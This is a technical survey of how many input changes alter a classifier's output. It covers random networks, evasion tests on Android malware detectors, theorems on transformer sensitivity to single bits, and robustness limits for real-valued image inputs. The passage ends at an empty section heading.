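One test used Marabou, a program that checks neural networks by logical reasoning, to search two copies of a network for two nearby inputs with different answers. The networks took real-valued rather than binary inputs, and "nearby" meant that no input value differed by more than a small amount. For densely connected networks, Marabou found a pair within two seconds for one that reads handwritten digits and within 51 seconds for one that reads traffic signs. It gave no answer within an hour for two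 convolutional networks, the kind commonly used for images.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that tests on sampled inputs are always inconclusive, which is true only of claims about every input. A proof that no set of 25 flips can change the verdict on a particular app still holds for that app. Sampling can also support a claim about most inputs. If 1,000 apps drawn at random from some source all withstand k flips, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of apps from that source do. This claim fails if the source changes or if the attacker can choose which app to start from. Malware authors usually can, so fragile inputs matter even if they are rare.

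### Checking an input against a known one

A defender who has a trusted copy of an input can ask an easier question. Suppose the defender knows a string z and its output f(z), and receives a string x that may be an altered version of z. The defender must accept x if it equals z and reject it if f(x) ≠ f(z). If x differs from z but gives the same output, the defender may do either. Kayal and colleagues define the certification complexity of f as the resources this task requires for the hardest z.

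If we count the bits of x that the defender reads and allow no errors, the certification complexity is exactly C(f). Reading the bits in a certificate for z is enough, because if x matches z on all of them, f(x) must equal f(z). Conversely, the bits the defender reads before accepting z must form a certificate. Otherwise some string with the other value of f would match z on all of them, and the defender would accept it too.

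A defender who chooses bits at random and tolerates a one-third chance of error needs to read only on the order of fbs(f) bits, which can be far fewer than a defender who allows no errors must read. The reduction is large when z has a large flip distance r(z), because any string with the other output differs from z in at least r(z) of its n positions. For majority on 101 bits with z = 11…1, a defender who allows no errors must read 51 bits. If errors are allowed, two randomly chosen bits reveal a difference with probability above 75%, because any string with output 0 has at least 51 zeros. On a quantum computer, the number of bits falls further, to the order of √fbs(f).

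Kayal and colleagues apply the same change of task to other measures. Sensitivity and block sensitivity stay the same, but degree can fall because the polynomial only has to equal 1 at z and 0 at every string with the other answer. At all remaining strings, it may take any value between 0 and 1. Let deg_cert(f) be the degree needed for the worst z. It is at most deg(f) and at most C(f). For (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄), deg_cert(f) is 2, while deg(f) is 4.

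They show that, up to constant factors, bs(f) is at most deg_cert(f)² and C(f) is at most deg_cert(f)³. The earlier proof that r(x) ≤ deg(f) also gives r(x) ≤ deg_cert(f) if we take z to be the string obtained by flipping a smallest sensitive block of x.

The certification version of spectral sensitivity λ(f) is exactly √s(f). In September 2026, Kayal and colleagues asked whether Huang's inequality deg(f) ≤ λ(f)² still holds for the certification task. If it did, deg_cert(f) would be at most s(f), and fbs(f) would be at most of order s(f)², whereas the best proved bound on fbs(f) is s(f)⁴. A month later, OpenAI published functions whose block sensitivity bs(f) grows faster than s(f)². Since fbs(f) is never smaller than bs(f), the inequality does not hold for the certification task.

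## How many flips change a neural network's answer?

The exact methods above find the flip distance of one network at a time. For networks with random weights, there is also a theorem about the average. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied wide networks that read n bits, compute a score and give one answer if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Each neuron in between outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. For any fixed input, averaging over the random weights, the nearest input with the other answer is at least about

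√(n / (2π ln n))

flips away when n is large, where ln is the natural logarithm. If bits flip in random order instead, the number of flips before the answer changes grows in proportion to n.

A Boolean function chosen uniformly from all possible functions is far more fragile. Each neighbour of x has the other answer with probability ½, so at least one of the n neighbours almost certainly does, and the mean flip distance is one. Flipping bits at random takes two flips on average to change the answer. Random weights are therefore much more likely to produce stable functions, and the probability that they produce one as sensitive as parity is exponentially small in n.

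### Where the formula comes from

A random linear score gives the same formula with less work. Write the bits as 1 and −1, and let the score be

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / √n,

where each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has the same distribution, and its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8. Flipping bit i changes the score by 2|wᵢ|/√n, so a typical flip moves it by an amount of order 1/√n.

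An attacker who flips bits with typical weights, each in the direction that lowers the score, needs on the order of √n flips. Choosing the bits with the heaviest weights reduces that number. When n is very large, the heaviest √n or so of the n weights are mostly close to √(ln n). Flipping k of the corresponding bits lowers the score by about 2k√(ln n)/√n, which reaches √(2/π) when k = √(n/(2π ln n)).

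For n = 784, the formula gives 4.3 flips. The four largest weights that support the current answer are typically about 3.2, 2.9, 2.7 and 2.6. Flipping a bit with weight w lowers the score by w/14, so these four flips lower it by 0.81, just enough to change the answer when the score is 0.8.

Random flips mostly cancel out, so k of them move the score by about 2√(k/n) in either direction. This reaches 1, the score's standard deviation, at k = n/4, which is 196 flips. In simulations of actual networks, De Palma and colleagues found that changing the answer took about n/3 random flips, or roughly 260. An attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs about one-sixtieth as many.

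Majority on 784 bits has a mean flip distance of 11.7. It also uses a linear score, but its weights are all equal, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing which 1s to flip. Unequal weights reduce the random classifier's mean flip distance by a factor of about √(ln n), which is 2.6 here.

### From one layer to many

In a very wide random network, the scores at different inputs are close to jointly normal, and the correlation between two of them depends only on the share of bits in which the inputs differ. For the linear score, inputs that differ in k bits have a correlation of 1 − 2k/n. De Palma and colleagues show that in a ReLU network the correlation is never lower than this, whatever the number of layers. They then count strings:

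1. Let the score at x be z standard deviations above 0. A string k flips away has a negative score with probability of roughly e^(−nz²/(8k)), which is tiny when k is small.
2. Multiplying this by the number of strings at distance k gives the average number of them that have the other answer.
3. As k grows, the number of strings eventually outweighs the small probability. The switch happens near k = (z/2)√(n/ln n), and averaging over z gives the formula above.

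For a linear score of 0.8 on 784 bits, the average number of strings with the other answer jumps from about 0.005 at three flips to about 200 at four.

An average near 0 means almost no network has such a string, so the lower bound on the distance holds for almost all networks. A large average is weaker evidence that most networks have one, because a few networks could have most of the strings.

Experiments suggest that about as many flips as the theory predicts are usually enough to change a network's answer. For each input length n, De Palma and colleagues generated 1,000 networks with two hidden layers, each as wide as the input, and tested one random input per network. Their search repeatedly flipped the bit that moved the score furthest towards zero. The mean number of flips was 0.405 · √(n/ln n), close to the predicted constant of 1/√(2π), or 0.399.

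This search can miss a shorter attack, so they also tried all combinations of flips on short inputs. On 100 bits, the full search found that five or more flips were necessary in 8.9% of cases, compared with 11.1% for the quick search. Part of the gap is chance, because the two searches ran on different random networks. The share of cases where a single flip is enough also differed (38.3% and 35.8%), even though the quick search should always detect those cases.

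The constant also depends on the activation function. If ReLU is replaced with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, then for some weight variances the correlation between nearby inputs falls at a rate that grows exponentially with the number of layers. The distance still grows like √(n/ln n), but it is inversely proportional to the square root of that rate. If the rate doubled with every layer, ten layers would make the distance 32 times shorter, and a single flip would usually be enough to change the answer on a 784-bit input.

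### Networks trained to read digits

Training can change how many flips are needed. For example, if a network has learned to output the last bit of its input, flipping that one bit changes its answer on every input.

For a more realistic task, De Palma and colleagues trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits in images of 784 black or white pixels. The networks classified 98.8% of test images correctly. On random strings, their mean flip distance was still close to 4.3. In averages over 20 such networks, the distance was much larger on images of digits, but only on those the network classified correctly.

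| Mean number of flips found | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 10.61 | 1.42 |
| Test images | 10.47 | 2.30 |

The number of flips needed rises in proportion to the size of the score, in both trained and random networks, so the images that a network classifies with low confidence are the easiest to flip. A small flip distance is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong. All four figures come from the quick search, so the true distances may be somewhat smaller.

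A network's answer can be easier to flip on real images than on random ones. Both of the binarised networks that Shi and colleagues analysed were easier to flip on test digits than on the average possible image. A network's behaviour on random strings does not show whether it will be more or less robust on real inputs.

### Four features out of 10,000

Most of the evidence on trained networks with binary features comes from malware detectors. In 2016, Grosse and colleagues tested networks with one to four hidden layers. They allowed at most 20 changes, all additions to the manifest, the file where an Android app declares its components and permissions. Depending on the network, 35% to 84% of the previously detected malware went undetected after an average of 10.5 to 17.8 additions.

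Retraining on altered apps helped little. For one network, retraining on 100 such apps lowered the evasion rate from 73% to 67%, but retraining on 250 raised it to 79%. Reducing the number of features the network used usually increased evasion, because each remaining feature then had more influence. When the network used only features from the manifest, the evasion rate rose to as much as 99%.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, searched for the smallest change that would get each of 3,104 malicious apps past a detector. Each app was described by 10,000 binary features. Their attacker has full knowledge of the detector and changes these features, not the app itself. Three of the detectors they tested had been trained on altered apps, and one of the three, PAD-SMA, also has a second network to check for signs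 of tampering.

| Detector | False alarms | Median changes | Evaded within 10 changes | Within 50 | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.1% | 4 | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on one type of attack (AT-rFGSM) | 6.5% | 10 | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 9.6% | 30 | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.4% | 13 | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |

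Retraining helped much more here than in 2016. It raised the median number of changes from 4 to between 10 and 30, but also led to two to three times as many false alarms. The median was still 4 for all four defences that added a tampering detector without retraining on altered apps.

The formula for random networks gives 13 flips for 10,000 bits, about three times the median for the ordinary network. Training may have made the decision depend mainly on a few features, but the comparison is rough because an app's feature list is nothing like a random string.

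All these medians are upper limits, and PAD-SMA shows how much such tests can overestimate a network's robustness. Its accuracy never fell below 83% in earlier tests with 15 other attacks and no limit on the number of changes, but the new search evaded it 94.6% of the time. When the attacker did not know about the second network, the same search succeeded only 3.3% of the time.

### Spreading the weights and combining networks

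The organisers of the 2025 Android competition repeated their attack with up to 50 and up to 100 changes. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, who won the competition, also tested other networks of their own on the same apps.

| Malware caught after at most | 0 changes | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary network | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
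| Network trained on altered apps | 84.2% | 37.7% | 17.6% | 9.6% |
| Winning entry | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |

Sec-SVM is a threshold classifier like DREBIN, but its training method spreads the weight more evenly over the features. This makes it more like the majority function, in which every bit counts equally. It did about as well as the ordinary neural network. The network trained on altered apps wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless apps, above the competition's 1% limit.

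The winning entry passes each app through a sequence of networks, stopping if one is confident that the app is malicious. In a simpler test, one retrained network caught 31.4% of malware after 25 changes. Averaging its score with that of an ordinary network reduced this to 21.3%, while using the two in sequence raised it to 40.1%. An attacker can beat an average by lowering one combined score, but has to get past every network in a sequence. Some of the gain may come from the sequence being quicker to flag any app, since it also flagged more harmless ones (1.7% instead of 1.1%).

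In another part of the competition, the attacker altered working apps, again with at most 100 changes. The winning design caught 77.7% of these apps, and DREBIN caught 3.8%. This attacker had to keep the app working and also knew nothing about the detector or its features, so the difference between 77.7% and the 19.9% in the table does not show how much protection comes from the first constraint alone.

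### When the attacker can only add

Herzog and colleagues ran the largest recent test, on 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. Their attackers copy up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious app and never remove anything. One piece can add several features, so the number of pieces copied is not a flip distance.

An attacker who knew the detector and chose the best pieces could evade 11 of the 12 existing detectors in the comparison. Ten of those 11 then missed at least 95.7% of the malware they had previously caught, and the other, RAMDA, missed 64.4%. The twelfth was monotone, so it still caught all the malware it had caught before.

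Pieces picked at random also worked surprisingly well. Averaged over the non-monotone detectors, they succeeded 62.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the best pieces. In the theory of random networks, the gap between random and chosen flips is far wider. The gap is probably smaller here because code from harmless apps tends to push the score towards "harmless", whereas random flips push it both ways and cancel out.

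The constraint that protects monotone detectors also makes them worse at telling malware from harmless apps, because they cannot treat any feature as a sign that an app is harmless. When Herzog and colleagues forced all the weights of a two-layer network to be non-negative, its F1 score fell from 37.5 to 13.1. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Restricting only the last layer did not stop the attack, because added features could still lower the values that reach that layer.

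Their own detector, MalSets, loses less performance. It converts each feature separately into a list of 200 numbers and keeps the largest value in each position, so an added feature can raise these values but never lower them. Only the final weighted sum then needs non-negative weights. MalSets has an F1 score of 38.4, against 48.1 for the same design without the restriction. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector can be written in a similar form, as a monotone detector on some internal set of features.

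The alternative is to keep retraining. A further test retrained the detectors every month on 400 newly labelled apps, including altered ones. DREBIN still missed all the altered malware. For the unrestricted version of MalSets, the evasion rate fell from 96.5% to 24.5%, and the F1 score under attack was 36.7, close to MalSets's 38.4. But when attackers kept altering each app until the detector's confidence was too high for the app to be selected for labelling, the unrestricted version's F1 score fell to 30.3, while that of MalSets stayed at 38.4.

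## How sensitive can a transformer be to one changed bit?

Transformers are the neural networks used in today's language models. Like the random feed-forward networks in the previous section, they tend to compute functions whose output rarely changes when a random bit is flipped, but for a different reason. A transformer averages information from different parts of its input, and one bit among many has little effect on an average.

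### Attention as averaging

A transformer stores a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each position in its input. At first, each vector encodes only the position and its bit. Each layer then updates the vectors. First, for each position, attention computes a score aⱼ for every position j and takes a weighted average of all the vectors, with weights proportional to e^(aⱼ). A layer usually computes several such averages in parallel, each called a head. Then a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the vector at one position.

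If all attention scores lie between −A and A, no attention weight over an input of n symbols is larger than about e^(2A)/n. For A = 1 and n = 1,000, that is 0.74%. A flipped bit can greatly change the vector at its own position, but it affects other positions only through averages in which it has a tiny weight. Each layer multiplies the effect by at most a constant, and the number of layers does not grow with n. Michael Hahn used this argument in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) to show that changing one symbol moves the final score by at most C/n, where C depends on the model's weights. Recurrent networks, which read the input one symbol at a time and update a running state, have no such limit. Their state can hold the parity of the bits so far, and flipping one bit reverses that parity at any input length.

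A tiny change in the score can still change the answer if the score is close to the cut-off. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that computes parity exactly at every length. The first layer averages the bits to find the share of 1s, which identifies the position whose number equals the count of 1s. The second layer tests whether that position is odd or even. But on 99 bits, the model never gives the right answer a probability above 0.50005.

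Layer normalisation can make the model more confident. It subtracts the mean from the numbers in a vector and divides them by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε = 0, this step can magnify even the smallest difference to full size. Chiang and Cholak showed that in that case one extra layer makes the model as confident as one likes. But every implementation they knew of uses a positive ε. This caps the magnification at 1/√ε per layer, so the C/n bound holds again with a larger C.

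### Why parity is hard to learn

Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to compute parity, even though they had shown that suitable weights exist. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give an explanation. They define a model's blow-up on an input as, roughly, the product over all layers of the largest factor by which layer normalisation magnifies a vector. For long inputs, they prove that the mean squared blow-up is at least of order

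(average sensitivity) / √(n log n),

divided by a constant that grows with the model's weights. For parity, this is √(n/log n), so longer inputs require larger weights or more magnification. The average sensitivity of majority is only about 0.8√n, so the bound requires no growth on average. Strings with almost equal numbers of 0s and 1s are an exception. About half of their bits are sensitive, and the blow-up there or at neighbouring strings must grow roughly like n^(1/4).

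Strong magnification is fragile because it happens only when the numbers in a vector are almost equal before normalisation. A small random change to the weights destroys this near-equality and removes most of the sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin prove this for models with outputs 1 and −1. If all the weights change by a tiny random amount, then on long inputs the mean squared change in the output is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that is negligible for wide models. For parity the bound is 1, the same error as always outputting 0, halfway between the two answers. Weights that compute parity therefore stop doing so after a small random change, which makes them hard to find in small steps. The theorem does not describe the training process itself, and it holds only in the limit of long inputs.

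The effect appeared in experiments on short inputs. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and then added random noise to the weights. For parity, the damage from the noise rose steadily with input length. For majority and for the function that copies the first bit, it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely rose. In 39 successful training runs on 25-bit parity, the models became fragile just as their error dropped to zero.

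The same bias toward low sensitivity affects a transformer's outputs on inputs it has not seen. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 examples of random functions of ten bits, then recorded their outputs on all 1,024 strings. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the gap was largest with the fewest examples.

Parity becomes easy if the model is allowed to write down intermediate results. It can output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input bit. Models trained this way were not fragile even at lengths of around 300. The preference for low sensitivity applies to each step, and a long series of insensitive steps can compute parity, even though parity is as sensitive as a function can be.

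### One layer has average sensitivity of about √n at most

The results so far leave open whether a single layer could compute parity with some unusual choice of weights. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that it cannot. If a one-layer transformer computes a Boolean function at every length n, the average sensitivity of that function is at most

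√n · (log n)^c

up to a constant factor, where c depends on the model but not on n. Parity has average sensitivity n, which is far larger for long inputs. The theorem allows arbitrarily precise numbers, any encoding of the positions and any margin, however small. Their model has no layer normalisation. The proof has four steps:

1. Each head computes ratios of linear functions of the bits. The answer comes from the last position, so only the averages there matter. Once we fix the last bit, the contribution of position i to such an average depends only on xᵢ. It has one value for xᵢ = 0 and another for xᵢ = 1, so it is a linear function of xᵢ. The sum of the contributions is therefore linear in the bits, and so is the sum of the weights that the head divides by. For example, if a head weights each 1 three times as heavily as each 0, its average of the bits is 3k/(n + 2k), where k = x₁ + …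 + xₙ.
2. The rest of the computation is the same for every n. The feed-forward network and the final comparison of scores consist of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons. The condition for output 1 is therefore a fixed logical formula in the linear functions from step 1.
3. By a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg, one can eliminate all the intermediate quantities from this formula. This leaves a fixed number of polynomial equations and inequalities in the bits, whose degrees do not grow with n. In the example, the condition that the head's average exceeds ½ becomes 4k > n.
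4. A flip can change the output only if it changes whether one of these polynomials is positive, negative or zero. A classifier that outputs 1 when a polynomial of degree d is positive is called a polynomial threshold function. Kane proved in 2014 that its average sensitivity is at most √n · (log n)^(O(d log d)) · 2^(O(d² log d)), where O(…) stands for at most a constant multiple. For fixed d, this is √n times a power of log n. Adding up a fixed number of such bounds proves the theorem. (To detect when a polynomial is exactly zero, one applies Kane's bound to two copies of it, shifted slightly up and down.)

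For d = 1, the polynomial threshold functions are the ordinary threshold classifiers, whose average sensitivity is at most √n. The bound for transformers is optimal up to its logarithmic factors because a transformer can compute majority. One attention head with equal weights computes the fraction of 1s, and the model compares that fraction with ½.

The theorem concerns a single model that must work at every input length. For a fixed length n, a single layer can compute parity if it is wide enough, because a feed-forward network with about n neurons can turn the share of 1s into parity.

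A fixed-width transformer can compute parity with two layers, but only under unusual conditions. Kozachinskiy and colleagues list the earlier constructions and add one with four layers.

| Year | Layers | What the construction requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | Position encodings that depend on the length of the input |
| 2025 | 3 | Every position must see the whole input, and nobody has bounded how fast the position encodings grow |
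| 2025 | 2 | Each head attends only to the highest-scoring positions, and layer normalisation has ε = 0 |
| 2026 | 4 | Position encodings that grow like a fixed power of the position |

The four-layer model uses ordinary attention without layer normalisation, and it works whether or not positions can attend to later ones. Like the 2022 model, it checks whether the position whose index equals the count of 1s is odd or even. Its final scores are far from the cut-off on long inputs. This does not contradict the C/n bound, which assumes that the model's input values stay bounded. This model's position encodings include the tenth power of the position, which is 10³⁰ at position 1,000.

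### The sensitivity profile

Average sensitivity shows little about how sensitivity varies across inputs, so Kövér and colleagues study the sensitivity profile, which counts how many inputs have each sensitivity value. These are the profiles of the four running examples for five-bit inputs.

| Function | Strings with s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 3 | s = 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 5 |
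| First bit | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 12 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1.9 |
| AND | 26 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

Kövér and colleagues require a model to answer with a margin, meaning that its score must be at least some fixed ξ for output 1 and at most −ξ for output 0. Changing the answer therefore requires moving the score by at least 2ξ. If ε is positive, a single flip moves the score by at most C/n, so no single flip can change the answer once n exceeds C/(2ξ). Any two strings of the same length are connected by a series of single flips, so at any such n, a model that answers every string with this margin must give them all the same answer and cannot compute even majority.

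If ε = 0, magnification has no limit and this argument fails. Kövér and colleagues instead draw the weights at random from a bounded region. Let D be the number of entries in each vector and L the number of layers. They prove that, with probability 1, the model has at least

n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length n. With D = 129 and L = 4, this is n¹¹.

The proof works because strong magnification is unlikely at any given string. It requires all D entries of some vector to be almost equal, so D − 1 differences between them must be close to zero at once. Each layer adds random constants to the entries, and for small δ, the probability that these bring all the differences within δ of zero is of order δ^(D − 1). Without strong magnification, no flip moves the score far enough to cross the margin. In a wide model, the probability of failure falls so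 fast with n that its sum over n¹¹ strings and all large lengths is finite, which is enough to prove the theorem.

The theorem rules out any function with too few strings of sensitivity 0. Parity has none, and neither does the function that copies the first bit, because flipping that bit changes the output at every string. The copying function has an average sensitivity of only 1, so an argument based on averages would not rule it out. The theorem does not rule out majority, because most strings are far from a tie and so have sensitivity 0. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that random weights compute majority with positive probability.

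Copying one bit becomes harder for a transformer as the input grows. Suppose an attention head gives the first position a score of 10 and every other position a score of 0. The first position then receives 99.6% of the attention among 100 positions, 96% among 1,000, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained to copy the first bit could fail on strings longer than those in training, and that multiplying the attention scores by log n fixed this. This scaling effectively makes the model's parameters depend on the input length, which the theorem does not allow.

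At practical lengths, transformers can learn to copy the first bit. Kövér and colleagues tested models with two to six layers on strings of 100 bits. Before training, the great majority of strings had sensitivity 0 or close to it, under four ways of choosing random weights. After training on 10,000 examples, all the models had learned the first-bit function and majority perfectly, with sensitivities of 1 for the first-bit function and either 0 or about 50 for majority. Models trained on parity became more sensitive on some strings but never matched the sensitivities of parity itself.

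Randomness alone does not explain the low sensitivity before training. Kövér and colleagues note that a function chosen uniformly from all Boolean functions has on average one string of sensitivity 0, and about 37% of such functions have none.

### Training on flipped bits

A preference for insensitive functions can lead a transformer to learn the wrong rule from noisy data. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped each bit of the training inputs with probability p but kept the labels of the original strings. They then tested whether the model had learned the true rule for clean inputs.

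Transformers did well when the rule was the majority of three or five bits out of 20 to 50, and the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did when the inputs were noisy. But for these rules, unlike some others, the best way to predict the label from a noisy input is to apply the true rule to it.

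For most rules, the best predictor from noisy bits is a different, less sensitive function. For the AND of four bits with p = 0.3, even when the noisy string is 1111, the original was 1111 with a probability of only 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the best prediction is always 0. For random functions of many bits, the average sensitivity of the best predictor is about 0.43n at p = 0.1 and 0.34n at p = 0.2, compared with 0.5n for the function itself. Peters and colleagues tested transformers on 3,200 random functions that depend on five to eight bits. The transformers usually predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible but failed to learn the true rule.

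Any learner that minimises its error on noisy data would make the same mistake, so this result alone does not show that the preference for low sensitivity caused it. Peters and colleagues therefore chose a rule that is much more sensitive than the best predictor of the noisy data but predicts the data almost as well. Transformers still learned the less sensitive function. When the training objective also rewarded sensitivity, some learned the true rule, but only if the reward was the right size.

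### Random flips and chosen flips

Low average sensitivity protects against random errors. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p times the average sensitivity, a standard inequality cited by Peters and colleagues. For majority on three bits with p = 0.1, the bound is 15% and the true probability is 13.6%.

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue for measuring the effect of noise on all inputs at once instead of one at a time. The noise stability of a model f is the mean of f(X) · f(Y), where X is a random input and Y is a noisy copy of X. This measure also applies to models with real-valued inputs, for which sensitivity has no obvious definition. When they added a term rewarding noise stability to the training objective, transformers learned addition modulo 113 in about 3,300 steps instead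 of 4,500, and reached high accuracy at predicting the next word in Wikipedia text in about 75% fewer steps. These experiments measured learning speed and did not test resistance to an attacker.

Haris and colleagues also measured how strongly the output of three language models, GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa, responds to small changes in each of 256 input tokens (words or word pieces). Between five and ten tokens each accounted for at least a tenth of the total, and so together for at least half. The first and last tokens had the most influence. The measure uses tiny changes to a token's vector, so it does not show how many tokens an attacker would have to replace, but it might help an attacker choose which ones to try first.

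A function can have low average sensitivity and still change its answer when one chosen bit is flipped, as the first-bit function shows. Strings of sensitivity 0 withstand any single flip, but the theorem on random weights guarantees that only a vanishing share of inputs have sensitivity 0. For 1,000 bits, n¹¹ is 10³³, while there are about 10³⁰¹ strings in total.

If no flip can move the score by more than C/n, an attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs at least n/C flips for each unit of distance between the score and the cut-off. By Harper's theorem, √n well-chosen flips are enough to change the output of any balanced classifier on at least about 95% of long random inputs, so the score on those inputs must lie within C/√n of the cut-off. The constant C can be very large. If attention scores range from −10 to 10, the factor e^(2A) alone is about 485 million, so for inputs of ordinary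 length the bound does not rule out an attack with a single flip.

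## Which limits carry over to inputs that are real numbers?

A computer stores a digital image as bits, so a classifier that sorts images into two classes is a Boolean function, and every theorem about such functions applies to it. An image of 28 × 28 grey pixels, with eight bits each, is a string of 6,272 bits. But the number of flipped bits is a poor measure of how visible a change is. The eight bits of a pixel stand for 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a single flip can change its brightness by as little as 1 or as much as 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Raising a pixel from 127 to 128 is invisible but takes eight flips, because 01111111 becomes 10000000.

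Other encodings also have problems. In a Gray code, neighbouring brightness levels differ in exactly one bit, but in the standard version one flip also turns 0 into 255. Thermometer encoding gives each pixel 255 bits and writes the brightness v as v ones followed by zeros, so the number of flips between two images equals the total change in brightness. However, the image then takes 199,920 bits, and nearly all strings of that length encode no image, so theorems about random strings do not help. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) also lists thermometer encoding among the defences that researchers broke that year.

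In most research on images, each pixel is a real number, here between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The size of a change is the number of pixels changed, the largest change to any pixel, or the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Change to an image of 784 pixels | Pixels changed | Largest change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
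| Eight pixels from black to white | 8 | 1 | 2.8 |

Flipping h bits in a string of 0s and 1s always produces a change of Euclidean length √h, so a limit on the number of flips is also a limit on length. For real numbers, the number of entries changed does not determine the length of the change. Shafahi and colleagues made a standard network, ResNet50, label a photograph of an Egyptian cat as a traffic light in three ways: with a change of Euclidean length 10, with a change of at most 0.05 to any pixel, and by altering 5,000 pixels.

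### Limits at the worst input

The bounds from exact degree do not carry over to real inputs. They use a polynomial that equals the classifier's output, 0 or 1, on every bit string. On a solid cube of real inputs, no polynomial can equal the output of a classifier that gives both answers, because polynomials are continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1. A threshold classifier's score can still be a polynomial, but its degree does not limit the flip distance, even on bits. With real inputs, there may be no limit at all. For example, the score x₁ − 1,000,000 has degree 1, but the all-zeros input is a million units from the boundary. If every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, a classifier that compares the mean brightness with ½ also has a degree-1 score, and flipping its answer on an all-white image of 784 pixels means changing at least 392 pixels, or moving a Euclidean distance of at least 14.

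The bound r(x) ≤ s(f) carries over, with the same proof, if r(x) counts changed pixels and s(f) counts the pixels that can each change the output alone. The bound from copying a certificate also carries over.

These bounds do not limit the size of the changes. If small changes count, every non-constant classifier on 8-bit images has the same worst case, in which two images that differ by one grey level in one pixel get different answers. Such a pair must exist because if we turn one image into another that gets a different answer, changing one pixel by one grey level at a time, the answer must change at some step. We can therefore compare the robustness of classifiers only on typical or natural images.

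### The √n limit for spread-out inputs

Harper's theorem, which gave the √n limit for random bit strings, has counterparts for real inputs, known as isoperimetric inequalities. For independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1, the sets with the fewest points nearby are half-spaces, which lie on one side of a flat boundary. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, state the resulting limit. If a classifier is wrong with probability p, a random input lies within Euclidean distance ε of an error with probability at least

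Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so changes of length 2.33 raise the error to 50% and changes of length 4.65 raise it to 99%.

These lengths do not depend on n, while the length of a typical input is √n. For n = 784, a typical input has length 28, so the attacker changes it by about 8% of its length. On 784 random bits, going from 1% to 50% takes up to 33 flips, or 4% of the bits. Both the 8% and the 4% shrink like 1/√n as n grows.

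Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested such a limit on artificial data. Their inputs lie on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in n = 500 dimensions, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. They proved that if the classifier misclassifies a fraction p of the inner sphere, the mean distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest misclassified point is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√n. This expression is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and only 0.23 for one error in ten million.

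A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet a search along the inner sphere found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, and in every network the distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum possible for its error rate.

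The simplest design shows how such rare errors arise. After a rotation of the input, its score is

a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

and it classifies every point correctly if all the aᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. On a random point, the 500 terms average out, so individual aᵢ can be wrong without causing an error. After training on a million points, well over half of the aᵢ were outside the range, although Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of 10⁻¹¹ or less. An attacker can move the input towards an axis where aᵢ is wrong. After training on 50 million points, all the aᵢ were in range and no adversarial examples remained. As on bit strings, the limit does not apply to a classifier without errors.

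### A theorem for images, and its condition

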